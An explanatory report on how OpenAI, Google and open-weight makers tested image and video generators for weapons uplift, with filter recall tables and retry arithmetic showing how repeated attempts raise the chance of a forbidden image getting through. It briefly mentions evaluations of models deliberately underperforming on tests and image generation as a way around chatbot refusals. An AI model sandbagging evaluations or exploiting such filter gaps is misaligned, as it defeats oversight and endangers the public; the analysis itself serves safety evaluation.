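OpenAI used three methods in 2025 and 2026 to judge whether ChatGPT's image generators could help someone make a weapon. In March 2025, it relied on earlier tests of the language model that contained the generator. In April 2026, it showed generated pictures to a bioweapons expert, who thought some of them might help a novice. In September 2026, it gave the next generator something like a written exam, and the results fell below the company's danger threshold. The last two results can both be true, although they seem to conflict.

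### GPT-4o in March 2025: a known risk and no new test

When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, it said that without safety controls the generator could produce weapons schematics. It also described instructional diagrams as a new source of "both utility and risk". But OpenAI said in a footnote that the launch had not triggered any dangerous-capability tests beyond those it had originally run on GPT-4o.

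OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reported that, in the original tests, GPT-4o rated low risk for CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and model autonomy, and borderline medium for persuasion. Those were the four categories OpenAI used at the time. But the tests were of a model that produced text and speech, so they could not show what images it would make.

OpenAI did not explain in the footnote why it considered the old tests enough. Presumably it reasoned that the generator shared GPT-4o's knowledge, and that a model with too little knowledge to explain a weapon in words is unlikely to have enough to draw one. This is plausible, but training on pictures can teach a model what an object looks like inside, which a written test may not cover.

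The decision probably did no harm. On the GenExam benchmark, which appeared later that year, the same generator got only 13% of harmless technical drawings fully right, so most diagrams a novice followed would have contained errors. But OpenAI did not have that result in March, and it published no other evidence about the accuracy of the weapons diagrams.

It treated weapons instructions under ordinary content rules, in the same group as advice on theft. The whole group had 25 test cases from outside testers' conversations, compared with 1,266 for violent, abusive or hateful pictures, and another 309 from automated testing. An automatic grader checked whether the system produced something that broke the rules, but not whether a diagram would have worked.

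### Images 2.0 in April 2026: an expert reviews the pictures

OpenAI's language models became more worrying over the following year. In mid-2025, the company still considered its reasoning model o3 below the "High" threshold in biology, according to the technology site BGR. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which could research a subject in many steps and operate a web browser, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI classified the agent as High in biology. *Risky Business*, a commentary from NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the classification a significant and precautionary step.

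ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed in April 2026. It had much more world knowledge than GPT-4o's generator and could handle dense text. It also had a "thinking mode" that could search the web and reason before drawing, so a user could type one line and get a researched infographic.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 covers the weapons test in one paragraph. Testers wrote prompts meant to produce pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins (poisons that living things produce). A bioweapons expert examined the pictures and "in limited cases" judged them accurate enough to "potentially provide novice uplift on harmful tasks".

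This was a substantial change from DALL·E 3, whose testers had dismissed its weapons pictures as inaccurate two and a half years earlier. OpenAI responded by applying the safeguards it would require of a model with High capability in biology. These included a version of its biological safety rules written for pictures, which its safety monitor applied to all of the generator's inputs and outputs.

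The expert's finding does not establish that Images 2.0 had reached High, which requires meaningful help with creating a biological or chemical threat. A picture can be accurate enough to help a novice with one task and still leave them far from a weapon. OpenAI's wording reflects this distinction, since the company said it set its safeguards "as if" the model were High.

"Limited cases" is also hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish how many pictures the expert examined. Suppose the expert flagged three. If that was three out of 30, the generator's true rate of useful pictures would probably be between 2% and 27% (a 95% confidence interval). At the observed rate of 10%, someone would need about seven pictures for an even chance of getting a useful one. If it was three out of 3,000, the true rate would probably be between 0.02% and 0.3%, and they would need about 700 pictures. OpenAI's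 reviewers are much more likely to notice someone who requests 700 such pictures than someone who requests seven.

### What an expert can miss

Experts judge a picture's accuracy much better than novices do, but they are poor judges of whether a novice could use it. An experienced cook who reads "fold in the egg whites" knows how to do it, and may not notice that the recipe never explains how. Similarly, an expert may call a picture useful when a beginner would get stuck halfway through.

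The prompts may also have made the generator look more useful than it would be to a novice, since the testers probably knew better what to ask for. On the other hand, the testers may have tried too few prompts, or the wrong subjects, and missed the most useful pictures the generator could make.

When useful pictures are rare, even a careful reviewer's mistakes can distort the result. Suppose five pictures out of 500 are useful, and a reviewer recognizes all five but also wrongly marks 1% of the rest as useful. About half of the roughly ten pictures marked useful would be mistakes. A second reviewer working separately would probably catch most of them.

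Uplift always depends on a comparison, but OpenAI did not name the sources it compared the pictures with. If the testers used thinking mode with web search, some of the information may have come from pages that a novice could have found without the generator.

But a picture can matter even if it contains only information that a language model learned in training. OpenAI has trained its chatbots to refuse dangerous biology questions, and an image generator that drew the answers would let users get around those refusals. This is probably the best argument for extending the biology rules to pictures, and it holds even if the expert was somewhat too generous.

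### Images 2.5 in September 2026: an exam inside a picture

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 on September 8, 2026, in two versions called Sunburst and Flare. By then, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with the company's generators, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

This time, OpenAI adapted biology and cybersecurity tests it already used for language models. It told the generator to answer each question with a picture containing a scratchpad that showed its reasoning and a final answer. It marked only the final answer, using the tests' existing criteria.

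An image generator asked a harmless question, such as why a loaf of bread failed to rise, might make an image that looks like a student's exam sheet, with a few lines of reasoning above the answer "the yeast was dead". The generator gets full marks if the answer is right, even if the reasoning is nonsense, and probably gets none if the answer is illegible, however good the reasoning.

The scratchpad is there because language models often do better on hard questions when they write out the steps first. Whether this works in a picture depends on how the generator makes one. OpenAI described GPT-4o's generator as autoregressive, which means it produces an image piece by piece, and each new piece can depend on the earlier ones. Such a generator could in principle use the reasoning at the top of the sheet to work out the answer at the bottom. A diffusion model refines the whole picture at once,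 so the scratchpad would probably help less because the reasoning and the answer take shape together. OpenAI did not describe the design of Sunburst or Flare in the system card. With either design, the scratchpad would be short, because very few of the thousands of words a language model can write before it answers would fit legibly on one picture.

Still, the method has advantages over a single expert's opinion. OpenAI can repeat it with every new generator and compare the scores directly with those of its language models.

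Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the High-level biology safeguards as a precaution. That was the right decision, because nothing in the exam showed that the expert had been wrong in April.

The result may not apply to later generators. Images 2.6, which OpenAI released in November, can also make short animations, and a page of still text does not test whether a generator can show a movement correctly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card on the capabilities and safeguards of Images 2.6.

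### How a generator can fail the exam and still draw something useful

Someone can fail an aerodynamics exam and still draw good instructions for a paper airplane, because the instructions need only a few correct folds, while the exam covers the whole subject and has a pass mark.

In April, OpenAI checked whether any of the pictures would be useful, and the expert found some that might be. In September, it measured how well the generators answered a range of questions and compared the results with a threshold. A generator that makes one useful picture in fifty and answers half of the questions correctly could easily produce both results.

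The tests also involved different generators, so Images 2.5 might really be less dangerous than Images 2.0, perhaps because OpenAI filtered the training data differently. But OpenAI also reported that Images 2.5 drew more accurate infographics than its predecessor, and infographics were the kind of picture that had worried the expert. OpenAI could have settled the question by giving the exam to Images 2.0 or showing the expert pictures from Images 2.5, but it reported doing neither.

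The exam's main weakness is that it has the generator write text answers in the picture, so it doesn't test drawing. A generator could name every part of a piano's action correctly and then draw the hammers connected to the wrong keys. It would pass a written test on pianos, but nobody could build a piano from its diagram. Another generator might draw the action accurately because it was trained on many good cutaway drawings, yet be unable to explain what each part does.

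A low score can also have several causes. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that readers of a model report often can't tell whether a model did badly because it lacked the ability, because the testers failed to draw the ability out, or because safeguards got in the way. Putting the answer inside a picture makes this worse. Suppose that a generator knows the answers to 80% of the questions, writes 85% of its answers legibly and refuses one question in ten. If these are independent, its score is:

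0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.61

With a pass mark of 70%, the generator would fail despite having enough information to pass. Some of the lost marks reflect a real limit, because nobody can use an illegible answer. But a user can ask again until the lettering is legible, and safeguards don't always work.

The expert review is therefore better evidence about whether a picture could help a novice, because a low average score on other questions doesn't make a useful picture less useful. The exam is more useful for tracking how well generators answer questions from one release to the next. Measuring how much novices actually gain would require an uplift trial, and OpenAI reported none for either generator.

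### What OpenAI left out

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers how fully a developer reports a test, not the quality of the test itself. They wrote it for benchmarks, so it applies directly to the Images 2.5 exam, and most of its questions also make sense for the expert review.

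| What STREAM asks for | Images 2.0: expert review | Images 2.5: exam |
|---|---|---|
| The danger that the test is about | A novice making dangerous substances, such as biotoxins | High capability in biology, with no specific scenario |
| Results that would confirm or rule out the danger | No | A threshold, but no score that corresponds to it |
| An example question and response | No | No |
| Number of questions or prompts | No | No |
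| Scoring method | An expert's judgment, with no scale | Final answer only, by criteria that the card does not include |
| Who or what did the grading | "A bioweapons expert", with no further details | No |
| Agreement between graders | No | No |
| Exact model version | Product name only, with no mention of which mode | Sunburst and Flare |
| Safeguards active during the test | No | No |
| Scores and margins of error | "In limited cases" | No |
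| Comparison with people or other tools | No | No |
| Overall conclusion | Safeguards as if High | Below High, with the same safeguards |

The April card mentions one expert, so there was probably no second opinion to compare. OpenAI did not say whether the expert worked for the company or what kind of biological weapon they specialized in. The card's biology section gives a figure of 772 images, but that was the size of a set for testing the safety monitor, not the number of pictures the expert reviewed.

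The most serious omission is probably the state of the safeguards. OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures. If the testers used that mode, the expert may have seen less harmful pictures than the generator could have produced. The exam results are uncertain for the same reason, since a refusal and a wrong answer could both count as failures.

It would also help to know which questions the generators answered. OpenAI's October 2026 biology tests for a life-science model included an open-ended test on laboratory protocols and a virology test in which the model selects from a list, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). An image generator can answer the virology questions with a few letters, but it has to write much more text legibly to answer the protocol questions. OpenAI did not report whether it adapted either test for Images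 2.5. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI had already changed the protocol test from multiple choice to open-ended questions for an earlier model, so a test's name may not tell readers exactly what a model had to do.

STREAM also asks developers to say which results would prove their conclusions wrong. OpenAI applied High-level safeguards after a worrying result in April and kept them after a reassuring one in September. This is cautious, but readers cannot tell what result would persuade the company to relax them.

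OpenAI is justified in leaving some details out of the two image cards, as it was for DALL·E 3, because the pictures themselves may be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers omit hazardous details from a report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Neither image card contains such a statement.

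OpenAI publishes far more about its text models. The system card for GPT-6.2, which came out in November 2026, covers biological capabilities from page 7 to page 22 (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The whole system card for Images 2.5 is seven pages long.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization where two of STREAM's eight authors worked, also tested the text model and published the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. SecureBio tested several versions of the model, including one with no biological safeguards, and explained which safeguards were active in each.

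This arrangement also helped OpenAI fix a weakness in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely refused the requests in one of SecureBio's tests when one layer of safeguards was switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was probably never exposed to the problem, but without the outside test the model would have had one less layer of protection.

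The April card leaves out how many pictures the expert saw, though including the number would have taken only a few words. Text models deserve more attention than image generators because they can provide more information and answer follow-up questions, but that doesn't explain the omission.

### Nuclear weapons and explosives

OpenAI's thresholds don't cover every kind of weapon that a generator could draw. In the *o3-mini System Card*, from early 2025, the company's rating for severe weapons risks still covered chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear weapons. That April, OpenAI switched to the second version of its Preparedness Framework, and the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first to follow it. The new framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects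 for further research, and it has no category for conventional explosives.

GPT-4o's image generator came out a few weeks before OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear weapons as a category, but the launch triggered no new tests. By the time OpenAI asked an expert to review pictures from Images 2.0, it no longer tracked the category. None of the three cards reports an expert's opinion of a generated diagram of a nuclear weapon or a bomb.

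For nuclear weapons, this probably makes little difference, because the materials are so hard to get.

The risk from explosives is harder to dismiss. An ordinary bomb is very unlikely to kill thousands of people, so it falls below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But bombings are far more common than biological attacks, and a bomb maker faces fewer physical obstacles than someone who wants a nuclear weapon. A lack of information may therefore be a larger part of what stops a would-be bomb maker, and if so, an accurate diagram could make more difference.

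OpenAI prohibits weapons instructions of every kind and tests whether its filters enforce the rule. In the Images 2.5 card, the test category closest to weapons instructions is "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", which covers much besides bombs. These tests can detect a forbidden picture that got past the filters, but they don't measure whether anyone could have built something from it.

STREAM's scope is similarly limited. McCaslin and colleagues began with chemistry and biology partly because experts seemed to agree more about danger thresholds there than in many other fields. They expect the checklist to be fairly easy to extend to other subjects.

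OpenAI formally includes chemical weapons in its tracked categories, but it gave them little visible attention in 2026. The reviewer in April was a bioweapons expert, and OpenAI described the resulting safeguards as biological. Biotoxins belong partly to both fields because they are poisonous chemicals that come from living things. In 2023, DALL·E 3's testers showed that it drew a nerve-agent molecule incorrectly, and OpenAI has not said in its three later cards whether its newer generators make the same mistake.

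## Google's generators, Sora and open-weight models: risk judged from the language model

Few other developers have said they asked an expert to examine weapons diagrams from their latest generators. Google usually tests the language model underneath an image generator and assumes the result also applies to the generator. That is reasonable only if people cannot learn much more from a picture than from the same model's written explanation, and nobody seems to have measured this directly.

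### Google's image generators

Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro Image, also known as Nano Banana Pro, has sixteen rows of ratings for skills such as chart editing and doodle editing, but no result for pictures of weapons. For severe risks, Google DeepMind refers readers to its tests of Gemini 3 Pro, the language model on which it built the generator. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach any of Google's critical capability levels.

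Under Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a model reaches the CBRN level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google tested the model with multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and red teaming, in which experts divided attack scenarios into stages, tried to get the model's help with each stage, and compared its answers with what the internet alone offered.

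Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time by summarizing public information. Its answers usually lacked detail or got a sequence of steps wrong. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable but added little to what was already on the web. Outside testers found that the model might save trained people time in chemistry and biology, but was of minimal and "sometimes negative" use to people with less training.

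The multiple-choice scores are the weakest part of this evidence. Google treats them as an indirect signal, because an attacker would need the knowledge they test and much more. Epoch AI reviewed eight developers' tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk...* and found that models quickly reach top scores on public benchmarks, with uncertain implications for real danger.

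Google also changed its standard shortly before it tested Gemini 3 Pro. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had set off Google's early warning for CBRN, and the company could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level. It later concluded that the model had not. Google then revised its framework to focus more on expected real-world harm, and Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the warning, although it did better than its predecessors on some biology questions. The new standard may well be better, but the two models' results are not fully comparable.

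Google took this inference further in later model cards. It built Gemini 3.1 Flash Image on Gemini 3 Flash but judged the generator's severe risks from tests of a different language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the February 2026 card, Google DeepMind expected the generator to perform "similarly" to Gemini 3.1 Pro and therefore considered it unlikely to reach any critical level. Four months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) used almost the same argument for a smaller generator, but on the grounds that it was "less capable" than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

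The later wording is a better argument, because a weaker model should be no more dangerous than a stronger one that passed. But Google did not say which abilities it had compared, and a generator can be much better than a language model at drawing even if it is much worse at answering biology questions.

When a generator's risk is judged from a language model's test result, any mistakes in that result carry over to the generator. The contents list of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows about a dozen pages on CBRN, including a section on whether the model recognized tests and deliberately underperformed. If a model did this undetected, a generator judged by the model's score would also look safer.

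### Google's video generators

Google directly tested Veo 3, the video generator it released in May 2025. According to Google DeepMind's technical report, *Veo*, the evaluation covered fake footage of attacks that could cause panic if mistaken for real, educational videos about weapons, visual comparisons of dangerous materials, and videos about storing radioactive sources. Google concluded that Veo 3 was too inaccurate and inconsistent to "meaningfully assist bad actors in causing harm".

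The heading of that part of the report mentions chemical and biological weapons, but the listed requests cover only radiological and nuclear weapons, conventional explosives and missiles. OpenAI's recent image tests, by contrast, focus on biology.

Technical inaccuracy matters much less in fake attack footage than in an educational video. Google also found that Veo 3 often made small errors that revealed its videos were AI-generated, and that it tended to use dramatic angles and frequent cuts, whereas real witnesses usually film from one spot with a shaky hand. Both flaws make fakes easier to spot, but a developer could probably change a generator's camera style more easily than how accurately it depicts physics, so the difference in camera style was never likely to last.

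Google published less about weapons for its next major video generator. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), from May, does not discuss CBRN risks or report whether the generator reached a critical capability level. Google may have tested for these risks without publishing the results. It did consider some kinds of misuse, because it held back the generator's ability to change what people say in existing videos. Google also described the generator as a leap forward in "world understanding", which is a reason to repeat the Veo 3 test and publish the result. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* shows that Google updated the Omni Flash card in August and added a card for a successor, Omni 1.2 Flash, in November.

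### Sora

OpenAI said in its *Sora System Card* (2024) that it had no evidence that Sora, its first public video generator, posed a significant CBRN risk. It reasoned that such risks come from models that work with scientific knowledge, computer systems or autonomous decisions, all of which were beyond the scope of a video tool.

This was a fair description of Sora in December 2024, when it made clips of at most 20 seconds and video generators still simulated physics poorly. Outside testers in nine countries had also tried more than 15,000 generations, though OpenAI reported no separate result for weapons instructions. But a product's scope can change quickly. By April 2026, ChatGPT's image generator could search the web and reason about a subject before drawing it.

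OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) contains no statement about CBRN risk, although OpenAI advertised Sora 2's more accurate physics. The card's published safety results cover sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism. For these tests, OpenAI ran thousands of requests through a version of Sora 2 that did not refuse, then checked whether OpenAI's filters caught the unsafe videos. Weapons experts could have used the same version to see what Sora 2 would show without safeguards, but the card reports no such review.

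The question is now mostly historical, because Sora closed on April 26, 2026, according to a notice at the top of OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). Five days earlier, OpenAI published the system card in which a bioweapons expert judged that some still pictures from ChatGPT might help a novice.

### Open-weight generators

Makers of open-weight generators usually publish much less about weapons than Google or OpenAI do. Companies such as Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, mostly discuss sexual images and child abuse when they describe their safety work. None of the leading makers appears to have published an expert review of weapons diagrams.

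The gap extends to language models. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared seven developers and listed only one human uplift trial, by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. (OpenAI's GPT-4 trial was presumably too old to count.) DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI, which had all released open-weight models, were among the six with none. There is therefore often little evidence for judging an open-weight generator by its underlying language model. Many of these generators also use another company's language model only to read the request, so they may lack some of the information in that model.

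For now, the poor accuracy of open-weight generators provides some protection. They did far worse on GenExam than the leading commercial ones. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, but teaching it to draw a hazardous diagram correctly would require correct diagrams, and a person who already had those would hardly need the generator. The greater danger is that a future open-weight model will draw accurately when it is released. A company can add a filter to its service after discovering a problem, but it cannot take back files people have already downloaded, so assessment before release matters more for open-weight models.

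The same protection does not extend to fakes, because the best open-weight video generators come much closer to the commercial ones.

### Whether a language model's result carries over to pictures

Google's inference is strongest for generators that it builds on a language model. If Gemini cannot work out the correct steps of a procedure, it has no obvious way to draw them correctly. Most of what makes a diagram useful, such as the names of the parts and the order of the steps, can also be written as text, so the experts' finding that Gemini 3 Pro's written answers were incomplete is also evidence about the pictures.

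But uplift depends on what people can do with the information. Suppose that 20% of beginners succeed with a written explanation and 60% succeed with a video that contains the same knowledge. The video gives far more uplift. A language model could therefore pass a safety test because people could not follow its explanations, while a generator with the same knowledge could show them what to do.

A picture also has to show exactly where each part goes, while text can say only that one part is "near" another. A generator that has learned only roughly where the parts go has to fill in the exact positions. Sometimes they will be right, and the picture will supply a detail that the written answer lacked, but more often they will probably be wrong in a way that a novice cannot detect. The language model's result does not show how often each happens.

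A product's safety also depends on its filters, not just the underlying model. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous questions and add filters for text, but an image filter has to recognize the same information in a drawing. A good text filter is therefore weak evidence that the image generator is safe. OpenAI wrote a separate version of its biological safety rules for images, which suggests it did not expect the text version to be enough.

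Google's inference is reasonable as a first estimate, particularly while the language model is well below the threshold. It is much less convincing when the language model is close to the threshold, because a small advantage from pictures could then be enough to cross it. The inference also doesn't rule out that some individual pictures would be useful. An expert could check the generator in a few hours, which is little effort for a product that millions of people use.

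### What uplift trials have found

In Anthropic's 2025 trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps, according to the Future of Life Institute.

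Anthropic reported that participants with Claude Opus 4, its strongest model at the time, scored about two and a half times as high as the control group. This is a large effect, but in groups of this size one or two unusually diligent people can shift the average. Participants also only had to write a plan, not carry it out. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to the model because, given its test results, it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific or technical background.

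In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modeled on work with viruses. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The language-model group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences.

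The trial is good evidence that the language models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. With groups of this size and a success rate of 6.6% in the control group, the trial could reliably detect an increase only if the models raised the rate to about 22%, so it could easily have missed a doubling.

Google used preliminary results from what appears to be the same trial to assess Gemini 3 Pro. In its report, Google names Panoplia Laboratories as the organizer and notes that participants used an earlier Gemini model, among others. Google's evidence about its image generator thus comes partly from a trial of an earlier language model, and the tasks in that trial did not test generated pictures.

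No published trial appears to have isolated the effect of generated images. The Anthropic and Active Site trials compared people with and without a chatbot, so their results don't separate the effect of any diagrams participants may have requested from the effect of the text. To isolate the effect of images, researchers would need to give two groups the same language model and let only one group generate images.

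If 20% of the group without generated images succeeded, a trial would need about 290 people in each group to detect a rise to 30% reliably. Researchers could test a harmless manual skill to avoid involving dangerous information. They should let both groups watch ordinary instructional videos, since someone who knows the technique has often filmed it. A generated video would provide uplift only if it taught people more than ordinary videos did, or showed something nobody had filmed.

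### How much practical skill still protects

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, examined the Active Site participants' conversations with the language models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This may explain why the novices failed despite having plenty of information. The other explanation is that they lacked practical skill, which would support the view that tacit knowledge protects the public.

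Better chatbots will help if the novices failed partly because they followed bad advice, but they will not help much if the novices failed because nobody can learn bench work from a chatbot. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the advice had become more accurate by 2026. They still accept that practical skill matters, and compare a language model's protocol to a recipe book that cannot make its reader a great chef.

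In a December 2025 RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey are more skeptical of the protection. One example they give is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb and carried out his attack in 2011, long before chatbots could have helped. The case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes acquire the necessary skill alone, though it doesn't show how many others tried and gave up.

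Brent and McKelvey also questioned three language models from 2024 about a demanding virology procedure and judged their guidance accurate. They concluded that such models could already guide motivated users toward biological weapons. Conversations are limited evidence for that conclusion, because experts probably ask better questions than novices and notice when an answer is incomplete, and no novice in this test had to do the work. Active Site had participants do the work with help from newer models, and most of them failed.

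The two results are less contradictory than they look, because a model can give good advice to someone who knows what to ask and poor advice to someone who doesn't. Google's outside testers found a similar pattern with Gemini 3 Pro, which saved time for trained people but was of little use to others. Brent and McKelvey are probably right that developers should not count on the need for tacit knowledge to protect the public indefinitely. But the best experiment so far suggests that this need, together with the bad advice models gave, still protected people in 2025.

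### What known attackers have used

Attackers have already used chatbots. Las Vegas police said that the man who blew up a truck outside a hotel there in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. US federal investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had used an AI chat program for research. In both cases, the authorities described written questions and answers. No public account of an attack appears to mention an attacker using a generated picture as instructions.

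These cases show that some would-be bombers turn to AI, but they don't prove uplift either, since both men might have found what they needed with a search engine.

The biological cases also involve text. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed that September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Their intentions are harder to judge than a bomber's, because much legitimate research could also help someone make a weapon. Google's outside testers thought trained people, like these scientists, were the ones who would save time. Most uplift tests focus on novices, who have more to learn but are less likely to succeed.

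The record is incomplete because companies can look for misuse only in their own products and police do not publish everything they find. Accurate AI-generated technical pictures are also much newer than capable chatbots, so attackers have had less time to use them. Still, someone who wants instructions has a good reason to prefer text, because they can ask a chatbot follow-up questions. Someone who wants the public to believe an attack is real has a much better reason to use a picture, and people have already done so many times.

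## How well filters stop dangerous and deceptive images

Now that commercial generators draw well, their developers depend much more on filters. A filter has to recognize both diagrams that could help someone make a weapon and photographs that could fool the public. Filters catch most pictures that break a clear rule, but they do much worse with fake news images, which often look like pictures the rules allow.

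### Where a filter can stop a picture

ChatGPT can block a request before it generates an image. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, the chat model could refuse to start generating. For Images 2.0, OpenAI says safety classifiers do this early check. These are models that sort requests into allowed and forbidden.

If the request passes, a separate model called a safety monitor checks the prompt and any uploaded pictures, and blocks whatever breaks the rules. For Images 2.5, OpenAI also examines the prompt and uploads in combination. This matters for fakes because a harmless photograph of a railway station and a harmless request to add smoke can together produce a picture of an attack.

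The monitor then inspects the finished picture before the user sees it, in case it shows something that the request did not reveal. Video needs more checks. With Sora 2, OpenAI scanned the frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the sound, because footage of a newsreader at a desk can look harmless even when the newsreader is announcing a war.

In the last layer, AI models and human reviewers look through past conversations for signs of biological misuse, and OpenAI sometimes suspends accounts that show a continuing pattern. Suspension cannot recall images the user already has, but it limits how many attempts one person gets. None of these layers protects against misuse of open-weight models.

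### What the safeguards caught in Images 2.0

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with 3,112 adversarial prompts, written to produce all kinds of forbidden pictures, from sexual content to violence. A grading model rated each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to determine whether it broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which of the rule-breaking pictures its safeguards would have stopped. Thinking mode made so few of these pictures that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more.

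| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Rule-breaking pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Bad pictures the image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Bad pictures the prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Bad pictures at least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Bad pictures both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
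| Safe results, as a share of all pictures | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Rule-breaking images would have reached the user at almost the same rate in both modes, after 27 of 3,112 attempts in instant mode (0.87%) and 58 of 6,944 in thinking mode (0.84%). The safeguards' recall, the share of rule-breaking images they catch, was lower in thinking mode, where they missed one in eight, compared with about one in 25 in instant mode. But thinking mode often turned a harmful request into a harmless picture, so the safeguards had fewer rule-breaking images to catch.

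The low recall may be a side effect of thinking mode working well. If thinking mode had already dealt with the blatant requests, the harmful images that remained were probably the hardest to recognize.

A second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In instant mode, the prompt check caught 60 (69%) of the 87 bad pictures that the image check missed. That is not far below the 77% it caught overall, so the two checks seem to have few weaknesses in common.

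This calculation, however, depends on the grading model's accuracy. If the grader wrongly passed a picture, OpenAI counted it as safe, and a safety monitor that reasons in a similar way might well have passed it too. If the grader was wrong about just 27 of the 2,427 pictures it passed in instant mode, and the safeguards missed those as well, the true failure rate was twice the published one.

### Repeated attempts and suspended accounts

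A failure rate of 0.87% sounds low, but people can try more than once. If every attempt has the same chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.0087)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.58

So someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 58% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture.

Real attempts are not independent. If 27 of the 3,112 prompts always got through and the rest never did, someone who picked one prompt at random and repeated it 100 times would have only a 0.87% chance of success. But a person who learned from each refusal might do better than the formula predicts. OpenAI ran the same prompts through thinking mode more than once, so it must have some evidence about this, but it published only the combined totals.

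Suspending accounts changes the calculation more than anything else. In instant mode, the safeguards caught about 24 bad pictures for every one they missed, and a person who made 100 such requests would set off about 21 blocks, which ought to look suspicious. Suppose OpenAI suspended an account after five blocks, a number invented here because OpenAI has not published one. The chance that a bad picture gets through before the fifth block would then be 1 − 0.961⁵, or about 18%, however many attempts the person planned.

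With thinking mode's recall of 87.5%, the same rule would leave a 49% chance. Recall therefore matters even when the overall failure rate is the same, because a system that blocks fewer bad pictures for each one it misses gives reviewers fewer warnings. OpenAI could make up for this by counting harmful requests that thinking mode turned into harmless pictures.

### Wrongdoing, extremism and politics in Images 2.5

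In September 2026, OpenAI published separate results for nine kinds of forbidden content. The table shows how often adversarial prompts produced a rule-breaking image that reached the user, for Images 2.0 and both versions of Images 2.5.

| Category | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |
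| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Political content | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |

Both new versions failed more often on wrongdoing, the category closest to weapons instructions, than on any other category. It was also the only category in which they did worse than Images 2.0. OpenAI correctly says the difference is not statistically significant, since the percentages are consistent with six, seven and eight failures out of 245 prompts.

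The safeguards were less effective against wrongdoing than against the other categories. Of the Sunburst attempts that did not end in a safe picture, they blocked about 99% of those for sexual content but only 78% of those for wrongdoing. Nudity is easier for a monitor to detect than the purpose of a diagram, which depends on what the diagram means.

The perfect scores for extremism are weak evidence. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts, with Images 2.0 failing one. A generator with a true failure rate of 5% would get a perfect score on such a test about one time in seven.

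Images 2.0 also had a failure rate of 1.64% in this test, nearly twice what OpenAI had reported for it in April. The prompts or the grading had probably changed, so any such figure depends as much on the test as on the generator. At the higher rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent attempts is 81%, compared with 58% at the April rate.

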